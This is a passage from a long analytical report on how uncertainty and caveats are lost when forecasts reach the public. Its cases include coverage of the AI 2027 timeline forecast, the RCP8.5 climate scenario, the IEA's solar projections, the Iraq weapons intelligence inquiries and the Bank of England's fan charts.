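Each view is a number from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and the message's value is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. The researchers estimated s, the listener's openness to influence, at 0.45, so someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message of 0.8 would move to 0.58. In simulations with this rule, a balanced message passed among people who were already very worried soon became as alarming as their original views and stopped changing them.

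The estimate of 0.45 deserves some caution. Almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan, so the researchers used participants' opinions of chemicals in food and cosmetics as the "old view". Random error in that answer affects both sides of the comparison, which creates some correlation by itself. The experiment also made information easier to lose than it is for most forecasts, because participants spoke from memory, while a journalist or adviser can copy a sentence exactly. Even so, when HotNews.ro and Antena 3 worked from the same written article about *AI 2027*, one of them omitted the words "most likely".

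### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out caveats for fear of losing their audience. This fear was one reason Lifland hesitated to put a prominent warning on the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a related concern, that stating uncertainty reduces trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

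In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw either a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but the sentence clearly did.

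Across the four online experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number barely changed with a range but fell by 0.21 standard deviations with a verbal statement. On the BBC website, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain without measurably affecting trust. The word "estimated" alone had almost no effect, even on whether people noticed that the figure was uncertain.

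A larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics produced similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people and found that giving a range might slightly lower trust in a number but had no effect on trust in its source.

Lifland's fear was therefore partly justified. A general warning that a forecast involves a lot of guesswork resembles the verbal statements that reduce trust the most, while a range reduces it only a little. But losing trust may not always be bad, because someone who thought an estimate was exact should rely on it less after learning that it isn't.

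These experiments used facts about the present and the past, mostly with narrow ranges, whereas an AI timeline can span decades. Van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the unemployment range in one experiment, but this had no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because people didn't know what width to expect. Readers might react more strongly to a forecast of "2028 to 2060".

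Readers of AI timelines also have little chance to learn from experience. Someone who checks the weather forecast every morning can learn how often it rains when the forecast gives a 30% chance, but nobody can check a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 this way.

### Giving people a date for AI

In an experiment summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no timeline. Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Compared with reading no timeline, reading any of the three raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change what people wanted the government to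 do.

UC Merced's press release on the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which the study's abstract contradicts. It also says that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than an imminent disruption. Its headline obscures the finding that timelines in general did increase concern.

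The result suggests that some of the errors in the coverage of *AI 2027* had little effect on what the public wanted from government. If changing the date from 2060 to 2026 doesn't alter Americans' views on retraining or basic income, then confusing 2027 with 2030 probably doesn't either. But with about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.16 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect. It also took place in March 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now, and people read only one short text.

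People may also have held firm opinions already. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew little about AI and automation. Pessimism about its effects on work was still widespread, and many wanted the government to act. Someone who already expects AI to destroy jobs and wants the government to act has little reason to change their mind after reading a particular year in a forecast.

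Menon and Zhang varied only the date in their texts, each of which gave a single year with no range. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a forecast keeps its probabilities or the condition it depends on. A condition such as "unless governments slow it down" could affect policy support more than a date does, because it describes something voters can ask for. Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants a forecast with those words, then asking everyone which policies they support and, a few days later, whether the forecast depended on anything.

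### Officials as readers

Some of these problems clearly affect professionals. Senior intelligence officers disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant, and most of the people who overrated the likelihood of an invasion of Poland were professional analysts. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to attach fixed numbers to certain phrases, but whose interpretations still varied as much as other people's when the context changed. Officials who read AI forecasts seldom have such training.

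In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people with better numerical skills followed NATO's scale slightly more closely. The correlation was only about 0.2, so numerical skill accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. When the assessment used only words, looking at the scale again before answering also helped, but people who did this still performed worse than those who had the numbers in the sentence. Choosing more numerate officials or giving them a glossary is therefore likely to help less than writing "70%" in the briefing.

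The findings on trust and retelling are harder to apply to officials. An official can phone the forecaster or ask an adviser what "likely" means, which the participants in these experiments could not do. Officials also rely more on written documents than on conversations, and documents should preserve more of the details. But an official who has already chosen a policy has a stronger motive to drop an inconvenient caveat than a volunteer who was paid €15 to discuss triclosan.

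The experiment on AI dates provides the least evidence about officials, because it measured the opinions of people who don't make policy. Its results are relevant to officials mainly through voters. If an earlier date doesn't make the public demand new policies, legislators will feel little extra pressure when a headline reports one, and a forecast will have to influence them in some other way.

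## Climate and energy scenarios read as predictions

Climate and energy researchers have published long-range scenarios for decades, usually with a warning that they are not predictions, but readers have often ignored the warning. Two well-documented cases are RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway for climate models, and the solar power projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In climate science, governments also approve the summary of the evidence line by line, a procedure that AI forecasting lacks.

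### What RCP8.5 assumed

Climate models need figures for future greenhouse gases, and each run takes so much computing time that modellers can try only a few possibilities. Around 2010, researchers chose four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) from the scientific literature. The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre, a measure of how far human activity has shifted the Earth's energy balance. RCP8.5 had the highest forcing, and in 2013 the IPCC's best estimate of warming under it was 4.3°C by 2081–2100.

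Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, describe the world behind the number. Its population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Incomes grow slowly, countries trade little energy or technology, and clean power improves so slowly that coal stays cheaper. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, half the historical rate. Over a century the difference is large:

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, but 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

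A dollar of output in 2100 therefore takes about 1.65 times as much energy as it would if the historical trend continued. Total energy demand almost triples, and coal use rises almost tenfold.

Critics usually quote a smaller increase in coal use, either fivefold or 6.5-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting year, because coal use had grown by nearly 50% in the decade before 2011. That growth also made the scenario easier to believe when it came out. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries, and global emissions had risen by 30% in ten years.

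RCP8.5 was a high-end case from the beginning. Its forcing was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this percentile can't be read as a 10% chance, because nobody had designed the scenarios to be equally likely. If one research group publishes nine low scenarios and another publishes a single high one, the high one ranks above 90% of them however likely it is. Estimates of RCP8.5's likelihood varied widely. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, cites a survey of energy experts who gave it a 5% chance among possible futures without climate policy, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it at 35%.

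### How it became "business as usual"

The label came from Riahi and colleagues, who created RCP8.5 and called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case" in a passage that also stated its assumptions of high population and slow technical progress. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer about what he meant.

The design of the set encouraged the mistake, because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy. Researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction had to use it to represent inaction. The pathways' designers had warned against this comparison in 2010, because each pathway rested on different assumptions about population, the economy and technology. If one pathway assumes billions more people than another, some of the difference in climate damage between them comes from population, not policy. The designers meant to supply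 matching social and economic assumptions in time for the IPCC's 2013 report, but these arrived about five years late, in 2017. By then hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 business as usual.

The phrase "business as usual" preserves the scenario's main condition, that governments adopt no climate policy, but leaves out that most scenarios with the same condition had lower emissions. Readers will naturally take the scenario for what happens if nobody acts, when it was close to the worst that could happen in that case.

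Many researchers who called RCP8.5 a "business-as-usual" scenario worked in other fields and had little reason to question the label. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral experiments, uses it to introduce RCP8.5 to marine biologists. According to Hausfather, the US government prominently claimed in its Fourth National Climate Assessment that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. When that assessment came out in November 2018, The New York Times reported that climate change could cut the American economy by as much as 10% by 2100, a figure from the hottest outcomes under RCP8.5.

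Senior scientists also defended the "business-as-usual" label. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes a 2021 statement by Chris Field, a former IPCC co-chair, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, that the description "remains 100% accurate". They defended it as a description of fossil-fuel growth without climate policy. That fits the scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario the most likely future of that kind.

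### The dispute over emissions

In January 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, argued in *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. Global coal use had peaked some years earlier, and they expected existing policies to lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5.

Some climate scientists disliked the commentary for reasons mostly unrelated to coal. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that a Wall Street Journal opinion piece had already used a similar article by Hausfather to play down the need for rapid emissions cuts. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, wrote on RealClimate (2020) that he was happy to drop the phrase "business-as-usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive. He was probably right for most papers about the physics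 of warming, since a model's response to a given amount of carbon dioxide doesn't depend on the scenario's name. The name matters much more in a study of future damage, because readers will take the results as an estimate of what they face.

In 2017 Justin Ritchie, an energy researcher, and Hadi Dowlatabadi called the scenario's fivefold growth in coal "exceptionally unlikely". The harshest criticism came in 2021, when Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, described the misuse of such scenarios as one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. In 2022, with Matthew Burgess, they selected the IPCC scenarios whose fossil-fuel emissions best matched the growth observed since 2005 and the IEA's projections to 2050. In these scenarios, the world warms by between 2 and 3°C by 2100, with a median of 2.2°C.

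In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario, writing that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it" (quoted in the Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*). Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, a closer match than any of the other three pathways. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies, and that decisions about physical risk mostly concern those decades.

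A match on cumulative emissions is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose emissions follow a scenario exactly for ten years, then fall steadily behind it and are 5% lower by the end of year 15. The average shortfall in the last five years is 2.5%. If annual emissions are otherwise about level, the shortfall in the 15-year total is

2.5% × 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.8%.

So emissions can be within 1% of a scenario's total even after they have clearly left its path. Peters told Hausfather in 2019 that every scenario looks on track in its early years because modellers start them all from the same base year.

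The claim about mid-century is weaker still. TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, reports that in the chart by Schwalm and colleagues, emissions by 2050 under both existing and announced policies fall midway between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. The chart therefore supports a scenario between the two about as well as it supports RCP8.5. Under the same method, two medium scenarios from the set that replaced the RCPs fit near-term emissions much better than the new 8.5 scenario does. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions over the past decade have followed RCP4.5 more closely.

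Schwalm and colleagues made a better argument about climate feedbacks. Thawing permafrost and changes in wildfires could release carbon that the scenarios leave out, so moderate human emissions might still produce severe warming. Hausfather's 2019 article gives a partial estimate of the effect of feedbacks. When researchers ran climate models with RCP8.5's emissions instead of its fixed concentrations, the forcing rose by about 0.25 watts per square metre, a tenth of the gap between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. Those models left out some feedbacks, so the true effect could be larger. Feedbacks are a good reason to study high warming, but they don't justify calling RCP8.5's coal use the expected course.

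Both sides took their post-2020 figures from the IEA, so they were judging one set of projections against another. The IEA's projections came with a similar warning that they were not forecasts.

### The executive order of May 2025

*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, cites RCP8.5 as an example of federal agencies using science in a "highly misleading manner". It says RCP8.5's coal use exceeds estimates of recoverable reserves, and that scientists have warned against presenting the scenario as a likely outcome.

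Scientists had said this. But the order criticizes agencies for using RCP8.5 to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario, which was its intended purpose. The misuse was calling it the expected future, and the order doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

Its rules for federal employees would restore much of what usually gets lost from a forecast. Employees must be open about how likely their scenarios are, communicate uncertainty, and mention important assumptions when they report a model's results. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios in decisions only where the law requires it or where the scenario is "otherwise pertinent". The second exception could be very broad, since anyone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to consider unlikely floods.

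Critics objected mainly to who would apply the rules. The order requires each agency head to choose a senior appointee, who may be a presidential appointee, to oversee alleged violations and the correction of scientific information. Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *Trump’s Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the order a smoke screen for a political agenda. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, was milder, calling the goal noble but confusing and the order's opening claim about falling trust in scientists too simple. Requiring caveats is useful, but an official who decides which scenarios are too unlikely to use can also exclude inconvenient ones.

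### The new range

The scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment no longer include SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that its emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They propose seven new scenarios. Before submitting the paper, they sent drafts to an advisory group of about 80 people and then to open review.

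Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new sets of scenarios through the same simple climate model. The table gives some of his results. The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the model's outcomes.

| Scenario | Total CO₂, 2024 to 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High (new) | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |
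| Medium (new) | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Very low (new) | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1 to 2.5) |

Warming above 4°C remains possible even in the new set of scenarios, because the climate may respond more strongly than the central estimate implies. The lowest scenarios also became less favourable, and all of them now overshoot 1.5°C at least temporarily.

Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities. They write that others have tried to produce them, but that the methods involve subjective choices the research community does not widely share. The executive order requires American agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are, so the agencies will have to supply their own estimates or say that no agreed ones exist. The new names could also mislead readers. The medium scenario assumes that governments keep their 2025 policies unchanged. Its designers say it should not be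 considered the most likely, but "medium" sounds like a central estimate and could easily become the next "business as usual".

Six weeks after the paper appeared, Trump posted that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were "wrong". McSweeney and colleagues pointed out that a scenario is not a prediction, that the IPCC had published no such admission, and that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios. The New York Post had reported that the IPCC "had quietly adjusted" the scenarios, although the review had been public.

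Scientists disagree about how to describe the change. Chris Smith, one of the paper's authors, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions. Pielke doubts that cheap renewables or climate policy made the difference. He also writes that the old high scenarios describe "impossible futures". That is stronger than the paper's wording, which defines a scenario as plausible if its chance is not negligible.

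*On the death of RCP8.5*, an article by Hausfather, Peters and the climate scientist Piers Forster reposted by Skeptical Science, tries to separate how much of the fall in expected warming is progress and how much is correction of a high starting point. Expected warming now looks about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5. The average scenario without climate policy gave only about 3.5°C, and policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C from that level. The other 1°C was the gap between a high-end scenario and an average one, and it would have disappeared if everyone had used the average from the start. Hausfather, Peters and Forster concede that nobody knows how much warming the world was really heading for.

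### How governments approve the IPCC's summaries

RCP8.5 lost its caveats mostly through carelessness, but governments can deliberately remove findings from the IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers. The authors draft a summary and governments comment on it, then delegates and authors meet for about a week to go through it line by line. Delegates must reach consensus on every sentence, including its defined terms for likelihood. The authors must confirm that any new wording agrees with the underlying chapters, so governments can soften or delete a finding but can't insert one that the chapters contradict. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without negotiating their text.

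In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions, which later scored lowest for readability in Barkemeyer and colleagues' study. The draft included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Upper-middle-income countries, including China, had been catching up with rich ones in total emissions, though not in emissions per person. The 1992 climate treaty places the heaviest duties on a fixed list of richer countries. Several developing countries objected to the figures because they feared that rivals would use the income groups to shift some of those duties onto them in the negotiations leading to the 2015 Paris conference. The figures were removed from the summary, but the full report kept the analysis.

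The section on international cooperation shrank even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the examples. He said one or two countries could sometimes get a sentence removed, and suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. His account may be biased because he opposed the cuts and lost, but other authors publicly described similar ones.

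The Berlin delegates removed material because they understood how others could use it, unlike a journalist who drops a qualifier without understanding it. Their objections to the figures also had some merit. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues, who all helped write the report, argued in *Science* that no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. A chart of total emissions draws attention to China's growth, while one of emissions per person draws attention to American and European consumption.

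The argument for approval is that it gives governments ownership of the findings. A minister who dislikes a sentence in the summary has to explain why the government's own delegation agreed to it. This argument has some force, but approval doesn't guarantee support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. They disputed the verb and not the findings, so the earlier approval may have limited what they could object to.

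### The IEA's solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its main scenarios are projections, each based on a stated set of government policies. One long-running scenario counts only policies already in force. Another, now called the Stated Policies Scenario, also counts some that governments have announced but not yet adopted.

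Readers have often treated the International Energy Agency's (IEA) scenarios as forecasts. In 2024 The Economist wrote that the agency had "predicted" in 2009 that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. The 2009 figure implied adding about 10 or 11 gigawatts a year. In 2023 alone the world added roughly 350 to 450 gigawatts, depending on how one measures capacity, which is more than the total projected for 2030. The best-known version of this criticism is a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that plots actual solar installations as a steep curve and each year's IEA projection as a nearly flat line starting from a higher point than the last.

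The agency has repeatedly replied that its scenarios are not forecasts. If governments adopt new subsidies after an outlook is published, solar power should grow faster than the outlook shows, and this doesn't mean the outlook was wrong. This defence is correct in principle, and China and several European countries did expand their support for solar power.

It explains only part of the gap, though. A projection also depends on assumptions about cost, and an agency can get these wrong even if policy stays the same. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the world's cumulative production has doubled. Growth from 23 to 244 gigawatts is about 3.4 doublings, so at that rate the price would fall to

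0.8^3.4 ≈ 47%

of its starting level. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, which brings the next doubling sooner. Nearly flat projections, repeated year after year while prices kept falling, suggest that the agency underestimated this process. It also underestimated solar power in its shorter-term reports, which it does call forecasts. According to the energy analyst Nat Bullard, as cited by The Economist, installations in most of the 2010s typically beat the agency's five-year forecasts by 235%. The word "projection" can't excuse those.

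Supporters of renewables made most of these complaints in the 2010s, but by 2025 the pressure came from the opposite side. The International Energy Agency's Stated Policies Scenario showed world oil demand peaking around 2030, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the idea of a peak nonsense. In July 2025 Wright said the United States would either reform the agency or leave it.

That November the agency brought back its Current Policies Scenario, which it had dropped in 2020. The scenario counts only policies already in force and assumes that new technologies spread more slowly. Oil demand keeps growing, to about 113 million barrels a day in 2050, and warming reaches about 2.9°C in 2100, compared with about 2.5°C under stated policies. The agency presented the scenario as one of several possible paths and again said that none was a forecast.

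The timing suggests that American pressure influenced the decision, but does not prove it. There was also a good analytical case for bringing back the old scenario, because governments had begun to abandon climate policies they had announced, and the scenario let readers see how much the oil peak depended on such promises. The pressure could more easily affect which scenario people thought the agency believed. Some commentators treated the old scenario's return as an admission that the peak had been a mistake, although the agency had published it alongside the scenario that still showed the peak.

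### How far the comparison with AI holds

The year in *AI 2027* affected readers in much the same way as the phrase "business as usual". In both cases the scenario's creators chose the words themselves and explained them less clearly than they later wished, and readers remembered the words but not the explanation. After the scenarios were revised, Trump's use of "wrong" and the January 2026 headlines about a delayed apocalypse both presented an updated range of possibilities as a failed prediction. More than half of the apparent fall in expected warming came from comparing a high-end case with a middling one. Similarly, about half of the seven-year delay reported in newspapers came from comparing different statistics and different people's forecasts.

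The climate scenario RCP8.5 came without a probability, so later accounts had none to omit. Its designers had declined to give one, and readers assumed the scenario was likely. AI forecasters usually publish probabilities, so a careful journalist can correct the impression a title leaves. The dates the AI Futures Project has published since August 2026 are a partial exception, because they depend on a condition to which the project has assigned no probability.

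AI researchers also have no agreed set of scenarios. Two climate studies that use RCP8.5 assume the same greenhouse gas concentrations, so readers can compare them directly, whereas two AI forecasts may differ in the milestone they predict, the conditions they assume and the method they use. A common set would make AI forecasts easier to compare, but any mistake in it would spread to the forecasts that used it. Pielke counts tens of thousands of papers that used the extreme climate scenarios. The closest AI forecasters have to a shared input is METR's chart of time horizons, and an error in its slope would affect many timelines.

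No body of governments approves AI findings line by line either. The *International AI Safety Report* has an advisory panel with government representatives, but its expert authors control the text, so governments cannot delete passages as they did in Berlin. No government has formally agreed to anything in the report either, so von der Leyen's budget speech did not contradict any text that her institution had approved.

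An approval process like the IPCC's would probably be too slow for AI timeline forecasts. Work on the new climate scenarios began in June 2023, and Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives 2028 or 2029 as the expected date for the IPCC report that will use them. Kokotajlo's forecast date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by a year or more in under three months. Governments could more usefully negotiate the parts that change slowly, such as milestone definitions and the conditions every forecast should state, and leave the dates to forecasters who can revise them.

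## Official inquiries into lost caveats, from Iraq to the Bank of England

In July 2004 two official inquiries, one American and one British, reported on how their governments had described Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. The investigators could compare secret assessments with the public versions and question the people responsible, so they could often find the step at which a qualifier disappeared. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had similar access when he reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2023 and 2024, and he attended the meetings at which the Bank made its interest-rate decision.

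Governments and central banks usually order inquiries after something has gone wrong, so these three don't cover cases in which caveats survived. They also don't concern long-range forecasts, because the intelligence agencies were mostly judging what Iraq already had and the Bank forecasts three years ahead.

### The American estimate and its public version

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. The agencies finished it in weeks instead of the usual months and released a public "white paper" in October. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in its report of 9 July 2004. The table lists some of the differences, taken from the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

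| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | "Probably" a few hundred tonnes |
| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological agents, though Air Force intelligence disagreed | Omits the Air Force's disagreement |
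| Delivering biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, plus "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

The agencies write "we assess" when they have inferred something and may be wrong. The white paper left those words out and so presented Iraq's renewed production of poisons as fact. It did include a "probably", but only about which poisons Iraq was making. The Air Force's objection mattered because its intelligence office was mainly responsible for analysing drone technology. The committee concluded that removing the agencies' caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

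Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had cut "we judge" and "we assess" for purely stylistic reasons. They expected the paper to represent the whole government, so "we" no longer seemed right. That doesn't explain why they also dropped the verbs, since they could have written "US intelligence agencies assess", or why they made the other changes. Neither George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, nor the official who had overseen the estimate could say who had added the words about the US homeland.

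The white paper's history may explain some of the differences. Officials began it in May 2002 at the National Security Council's request, months before senators asked for the estimate, and later merged it with declassified parts of the estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July 2002. So the paper was not simply a summary of the estimate, though readers had good reason to think it was.

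The committee found no political pressure on the agencies' analysts. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank that had published its own study of the Iraq intelligence that January, objected that the report gave "less than half the story". The committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, pointed out that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous. Careless editing would probably have produced some errors in the other direction, so this suggests a common cause, which could as easily have been a belief the editors shared as an instruction from above. After a year of investigation, the committee's staff didn't know exactly how the differences had arisen.

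Keeping every caveat would not have made the white paper accurate. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The classified text itself stated that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, with no "we judge" in that sentence. Some of the uncertainty had therefore disappeared before anyone prepared a public version.

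### The British dossier and the 45 minutes

In the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, Prime Minister Tony Blair said that Iraqi forces could have some of their weapons of mass destruction ready for use within 45 minutes. According to the Acronym Institute, the Hutton Inquiry revealed that the claim referred only to battlefield weapons, which the dossier didn't say. Without that detail, Salon (2004) notes, readers could have taken the claim to mean strategic missiles aimed at Israel or Cyprus.

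*The Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, 2004), presented by a five-member committee on 14 July, traced the missing definition to a classified assessment that preceded the dossier. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes intelligence assessments for ministers, had produced that assessment. According to The Independent, the review found that the JIC should not have included the claim without stating what it was believed to refer to. The dossier then repeated the claim, so a minister who checked it against the classified assessment would have found that the two matched.

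The dossier also left out the JIC's warnings to ministers about the limits of its intelligence, an omission Butler called a "serious weakness", RFE/RL (2004) reports. It described aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, but didn't mention that they would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used to enrich uranium. Butler found that readers may have thought there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. Blair may have strengthened that impression by telling the House of Commons that the dossier was "extensive, detailed and authoritative", according to PBS (2004).

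Butler said he had no evidence that the ambiguity about the 45 minutes was a deliberate distortion, but his report acknowledged a suspicion that the claim had gone into the dossier because it was eye-catching. So even with the documents and the witnesses, both inquiries could show what had changed but not establish why. Outsiders who compare a forecast with a newspaper article have much less evidence of the journalist's motives.

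### What the intelligence agencies changed

Butler's committee recommended a clearer line between assessment and advocacy whenever a government uses intelligence in public. Britain created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, whose office now publishes a "yardstick" that assigns a percentage range to each probability term. In December 2004, the US Congress required better safeguards for analysis, and a 2007 directive set common standards that require analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements and to explain how good their sources are. A 2015 revision added a numerical scale for probability terms, much as Sherman Kent had wanted half a century earlier.

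On the American scale, "probably" means 55% to 80%. If it had applied in 2002, readers of the sentence about the chemical stockpile would have known that there was a 20% to 45% chance that Iraq did not have 100 tonnes. That might have been a useful warning, but the scale would not have restored the admission that the agencies had little specific information. That admission concerns the quality of the evidence, not the probability. Two forecasters can both say 60% when one has years of data and the other is mostly guessing. Under the American standards, analysts therefore treat confidence separately and should not combine it with a probability in one sentence.

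A scale also wouldn't have helped with the 45-minute claim, because readers lacked a definition. In December 2007 the US agencies published the main judgements of an estimate on Iran, with confidence levels and a page explaining their terms. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. In a footnote, they defined "programme" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding Iran's declared enrichment, the part that worried many governments most. Anyone who repeated the judgement without the footnote could make Iran's nuclear work sound much less advanced than the agencies believed.

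### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England published its caveats, but the public and the press often missed them. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates to keep inflation near 2%, forecasts inflation, growth and unemployment every quarter. The central forecast is the mode, or most likely outcome, as is the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

Since the 1990s the Bank has shown the uncertainty around this forecast in a fan chart, which *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) explains in detail. Shaded bands around the central line widen further into the future. The Bank expects the outcome to fall within the darkest band 30% of the time and within the whole fan 90% of the time. Staff set the fan's width using the Bank's past forecast errors. The committee could then make the fan lopsided if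 it thought inflation, for example, was more likely to be above the central line than below it.

In a lopsided fan, the mode is a poor summary. Suppose inflation has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 30% chance of being 4%. The mode is 2%, exactly on target, but the mean is

0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.4%.

Someone who hears only the central forecast will not learn that the committee is worried about high inflation.

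Bernanke recommended abolishing the charts. Most of the journalists and market participants he and his team interviewed thought the charts communicated little, and news reports rarely showed them. He also found that the committee's adjustments had little basis in data, so the bands gave a false sense of precision.

The Bank's statistical record is better than this suggests. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that its inflation fan charts were relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as the charts implied. The growth fan charts were less well calibrated. The Bank can run this check because it makes a new forecast every quarter.

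Bernanke proposed replacing the charts with a regular section on uncertainty that would give the record of past errors and describe the risks in words. There is some reason to doubt the verbal description, because evidence on readers shows that they understand a numerical range much better than a phrase such as "very likely". But a chart can't inform newspaper readers if newspapers don't print it. Putting a numerical range in the same sentence as the forecast would avoid both problems.

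### Forecasting with someone else's interest rates

The Bank's forecasts are conditional, which makes them projections in the sense used for AI. The committee assumes that its own interest rate will follow the path implied by financial markets, that the government will do what it has announced, and that energy prices will largely follow futures prices. This lets the committee avoid taking a public position on its own future decisions or the government's, but the assumptions may not match what its members expect. Bernanke gives three examples of forecasts that were probably misleading for this reason.

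| Forecast | Assumption | Why it was doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| High unemployment (February 2021) | The scheme paying furloughed workers would end | Most people expected an extension |
| High inflation and a long recession (August 2022) | The government would not help households with energy bills | Most people expected help |
| A long recession (November 2022) | Interest rates would follow the market path | The committee probably expected lower rates |

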